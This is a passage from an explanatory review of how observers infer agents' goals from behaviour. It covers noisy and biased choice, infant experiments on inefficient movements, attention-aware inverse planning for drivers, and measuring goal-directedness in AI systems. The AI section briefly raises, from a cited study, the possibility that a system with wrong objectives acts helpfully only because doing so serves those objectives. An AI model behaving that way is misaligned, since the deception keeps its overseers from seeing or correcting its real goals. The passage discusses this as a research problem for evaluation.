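Allowing for a little error therefore makes the efficiency expectation much safer. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can be wrong about β, and even about the shape of the formula, and still learn what is best for the agent. But β still matters when there are only a few observations, as it did for the agent that might have been heading for A or B. The observer will also make a wrong inference when the agent's most common action is a mistake. If the student starts her papers too late more often than on time, the observer will infer that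 starting late suits her.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong value of γ or wrong assumptions about what actions lead to. Skalse and Abate require the inferred reward to have exactly the same best policies as the true one, but they expect slightly wrong assumptions to give roughly right answers. Their result therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with that of Hong and colleagues, who found that errors about short-sighted agents grew only gradually.

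### When mistakes reveal more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that an irrational agent can be easier to understand than a rational one, if the observer knows how it is irrational. In one simulation, a driver had to merge between two cars. The driver had one of four possible reward functions, which gave different weights to speed, so a random guess would be right 25% of the time.

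| How far ahead the driver planned | Log loss (lower is better) | Typical probability given to the true reward function |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 25% |

Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever they wanted, so watching them revealed almost nothing about what they wanted. Among short-sighted drivers, those who cared enough about speed tried to overtake by leaving the road, while the rest merged.

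Random mistakes can be informative for a similar reason. A perfectly rational agent always chooses the ball over the bear, whether it likes the ball slightly more or much more. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 chooses the ball 73% of the time if the ball is worth 1 unit more, and 95% of the time if it is worth 3 units more. An observer can therefore infer how strong the preference is from how often the agent chooses the bear, but needs many trials to estimate that frequency.

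The benefit disappears when the observer has the wrong model. Chan and colleagues had an observer assume Boltzmann rationality while watching agents with other biases. Its conclusions were sometimes worse than if it had ignored the agents' behaviour. For example, a short-sighted agent took a nearby reward because it never noticed a larger one farther away, and the observer concluded that the nearby reward was worth almost as much as the larger one.

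In many cases, an observer that knew the type of bias but not its strength still inferred rewards better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. These results come from simulated agents, whose biases the researchers chose. Real people have several biases at once, and nobody can look up their true rewards to check the inference.

### Movements made for their own sake

The dances and rituals that Schachner and Carey discuss look wasteful only to an observer who assumes the wrong goal. Bas and Mascaro (2023) note in *Infants are sensitive to the social signaling value of shared inefficient behaviors* that when adults see a movement that serves no outside purpose, they assume that the person's goal is to make that movement.

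An observer who adds such goals to the list needs to be careful, because any path perfectly achieves the goal of making exactly that movement. "It wants to make the movements it makes" is the fourth combination in the table of absurd explanations. It can be a sensible explanation of a dancer's movements, but it doesn't explain why someone looking for her keys moves as she does.

An observer can distinguish these cases by seeing whether the agent repeats its movement. On an open grid with four possible moves at each step, there are 4^10, or about a million, ways to take ten steps. Suppose the observer thinks the agent is equally likely to be moving at random or to have one of these movements as its goal, and that each movement is equally likely to be the goal. The first ten steps favour neither explanation, since that path had a probability of about one in a million under both. If the agent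 then repeats the path exactly, the odds become about a million to one in favour of a movement goal.

A path is also informative when somebody else copies it. Two people who take the same strange detour to a door are probably connected, whereas strangers might both take the shortest route. Bas and Mascaro tested whether 15-month-olds understand this. The infants watched two characters move through mazes along equally long and complicated paths. One character had no shorter way to its target, while the other ignored an obvious shortcut. For half the infants, a third character followed both of them along their paths. For the other half, it only watched. At the test, the third character approached one of the two.

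| What the third character had done | Looking when it approached the efficient character | Looking when it approached the inefficient one |
|---|---|---|
| Copied both | 21.4 seconds | 14.0 seconds |
| Only watched | 10.1 seconds | 17.5 seconds |

Infants apparently expected an onlooker to prefer the efficient character, but expected a follower that had copied the inefficient character's needless detour to prefer that character. The reversal was statistically clear (p < 0.001), although each group had only 16 infants. Bas and Mascaro accept that infants may have noticed which character was predictable rather than which was efficient. Either way, the infants used the detour to infer who was attached to whom, rather than treating it simply as a mistake. A model that attributes all wasted steps to noise cannot make that inference.

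### Agents that overlook things

An agent can also plan well but leave something out of the plan. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who first decides which objects to pay attention to and then chooses the best way to drive as if no others existed. The driver weighs how useful each set of objects is against the effort of keeping track of them. Habit also affects attention, so someone who learned to drive in southern California may pay less attention to ice than someone from North Dakota.

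In a simple grid version, a simulated driver tended to ignore ice and sometimes drove over it. Banerjee and colleagues gave 100 of these journeys to an ordinary inverse reinforcement learning model. The model assumed the driver saw everything, so it could explain the routes only by random mistakes, a different discount rate or a reward for driving on ice. Its best explanation still fitted poorly. The simulated driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, but the inferred driver crossed mainly one of them and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

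Attention-aware inverse planning instead takes the driver's goals as known and looks for the habits of attention that make the observed journeys most probable. Banerjee and colleagues tested it on ten traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains recordings from real roads. They simulated 215 drivers with different habits and recovered those habits well from 80 journeys each, or about 12 minutes of driving.

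The drivers under study were all artificial, although the other vehicles followed the paths of real traffic. Each driver attended to one other vehicle, chosen at the start and kept throughout, as the model assumed. The results therefore show that habits of attention can leave a recognizable trace in behaviour, but not that the method works on people. The method also requires the driver's goals as an input, so it cannot yet distinguish a driver who overlooks ice from one who sees it and wants to skid.

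Infants in Luo and Baillargeon's experiment with screens took into account what a person could not see. None of these studies tested whether infants also take into account that a person may fail to notice something in plain view.

### AI systems as the observed agents

An AI system can fit the definition of an agent, but an observer may not know what counts as an object or an effort for it. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. Their main target is a measure by MacDermott and others, which asks how well one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it is trying to achieve a particular goal. They raise several difficulties, using a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze:

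- **Ability.** If every path leads the mouse into the same black hole, wandering at random is as good as any other way of getting there. Its behaviour cannot show whether it wanted to.
- **Precision.** The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and it may want it now or later.
- **Other agents.** If two mice adjust to each other, each one's best move depends on what it thinks the other will do. The calculation quickly becomes too long.
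- **Location.** The mouse may only be looking for something yellow. That this leads it to cheese is a fact about the maze as well as about the mouse.

These difficulties show that the goal an observer infers depends on the observer's assumptions, as it does when the agent is a person, but some inferences are still better than others. Replacing the cheese with a yellow sponge would help to show what the mouse is after, much as Spaepen and Spelke's new toys showed how broadly infants interpret a person's goal. Rajcic and Søgaard also describe a partial remedy for the problem of ability. Everitt and others propose first measuring what a system can do, then seeing how fully it uses those abilities for a given task.

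*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) is more hopeful about measurement. It treats whether a system pursues goals, and which ones, as something researchers need to know to predict and govern advanced AI. It also gives a reason not to rely on behaviour alone. A system with the wrong objectives may act helpfully because that serves them. Its helpful actions then reveal as little about its objectives as an agent's trips to a ball reveal about its preferences when no other toy is present.

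Researchers can look inside an AI system far more easily than inside Alice's head, so her case is a promising model for studying AI systems. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside will help, because different systems may pursue the same goal by different internal means. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two sorting tasks, then trained another network to identify each one's task from its weights. It did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about AI agents, because sorting points into two groups is hardly a goal, and because researchers usually examine a network's activity while it works rather than its raw weights.

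The infant expectations themselves may fit AI systems badly. A program that works on files has no reason to value a physical object over a place, though it may still prioritize a particular file over the folder it is in. Effort is harder to judge, because a program may need less of it to read a thousand pages than to ask one question. A route that looks wasteful to a person may therefore be the most efficient one available. Rajcic and Søgaard add that mice seem to learn how far they have progressed through a task, without necessarily representing its goal. If AI systems do the same, each step may be sensible even though the whole path is not the shortest.

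### What a revisable assumption costs

A strong assumption about how agents choose lets an observer learn their goals from little data, but does more harm when it is false. Hong and colleagues mention people who control a robotic arm with an unfamiliar device, which causes the robot to infer the wrong goal. Suppose a woman uses a joystick to move a robotic arm towards a ball on the left or a bear on the right. Two observers start by assuming she is equally likely to want either toy.

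The fixed observer assumes that she moves the arm towards the toy she wants 95% of the time. The flexible observer thinks there is a 10% chance that she has left and right mixed up, in which case she moves the arm the wrong way 95% of the time. Both see her move the arm towards the ball three times. They may then see her do two test tasks in which someone has told her what to reach for.

| What the observers have seen | Fixed observer's probability that she wants the ball | Flexible observer's probability |
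|---|---|---|
| Three movements towards the ball | Over 0.999 | 0.90 |
| The same, and two correct movements in the test tasks | Over 0.999 | Over 0.999 |
| The same, but two wrong movements in the test tasks | Over 0.999 | 0.02 |

If the woman understands the joystick, the fixed observer is right almost at once, while the flexible observer needs the test tasks before it can be equally sure. If she has the directions mixed up, the fixed observer confidently reaches the wrong conclusion and never corrects it.

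More data of the same kind would not help the flexible observer. After a hundred more movements towards the ball, its probability would still be 0.90, because a confused woman who wants the bear would make the same movements. It needs cases in which it already knows the goal, and more of them when people can be biased in more ways. In Shah and colleagues' mazes, the program that learned from simulated agents with known rewards used seven of these demonstrations for every one it had to interpret.
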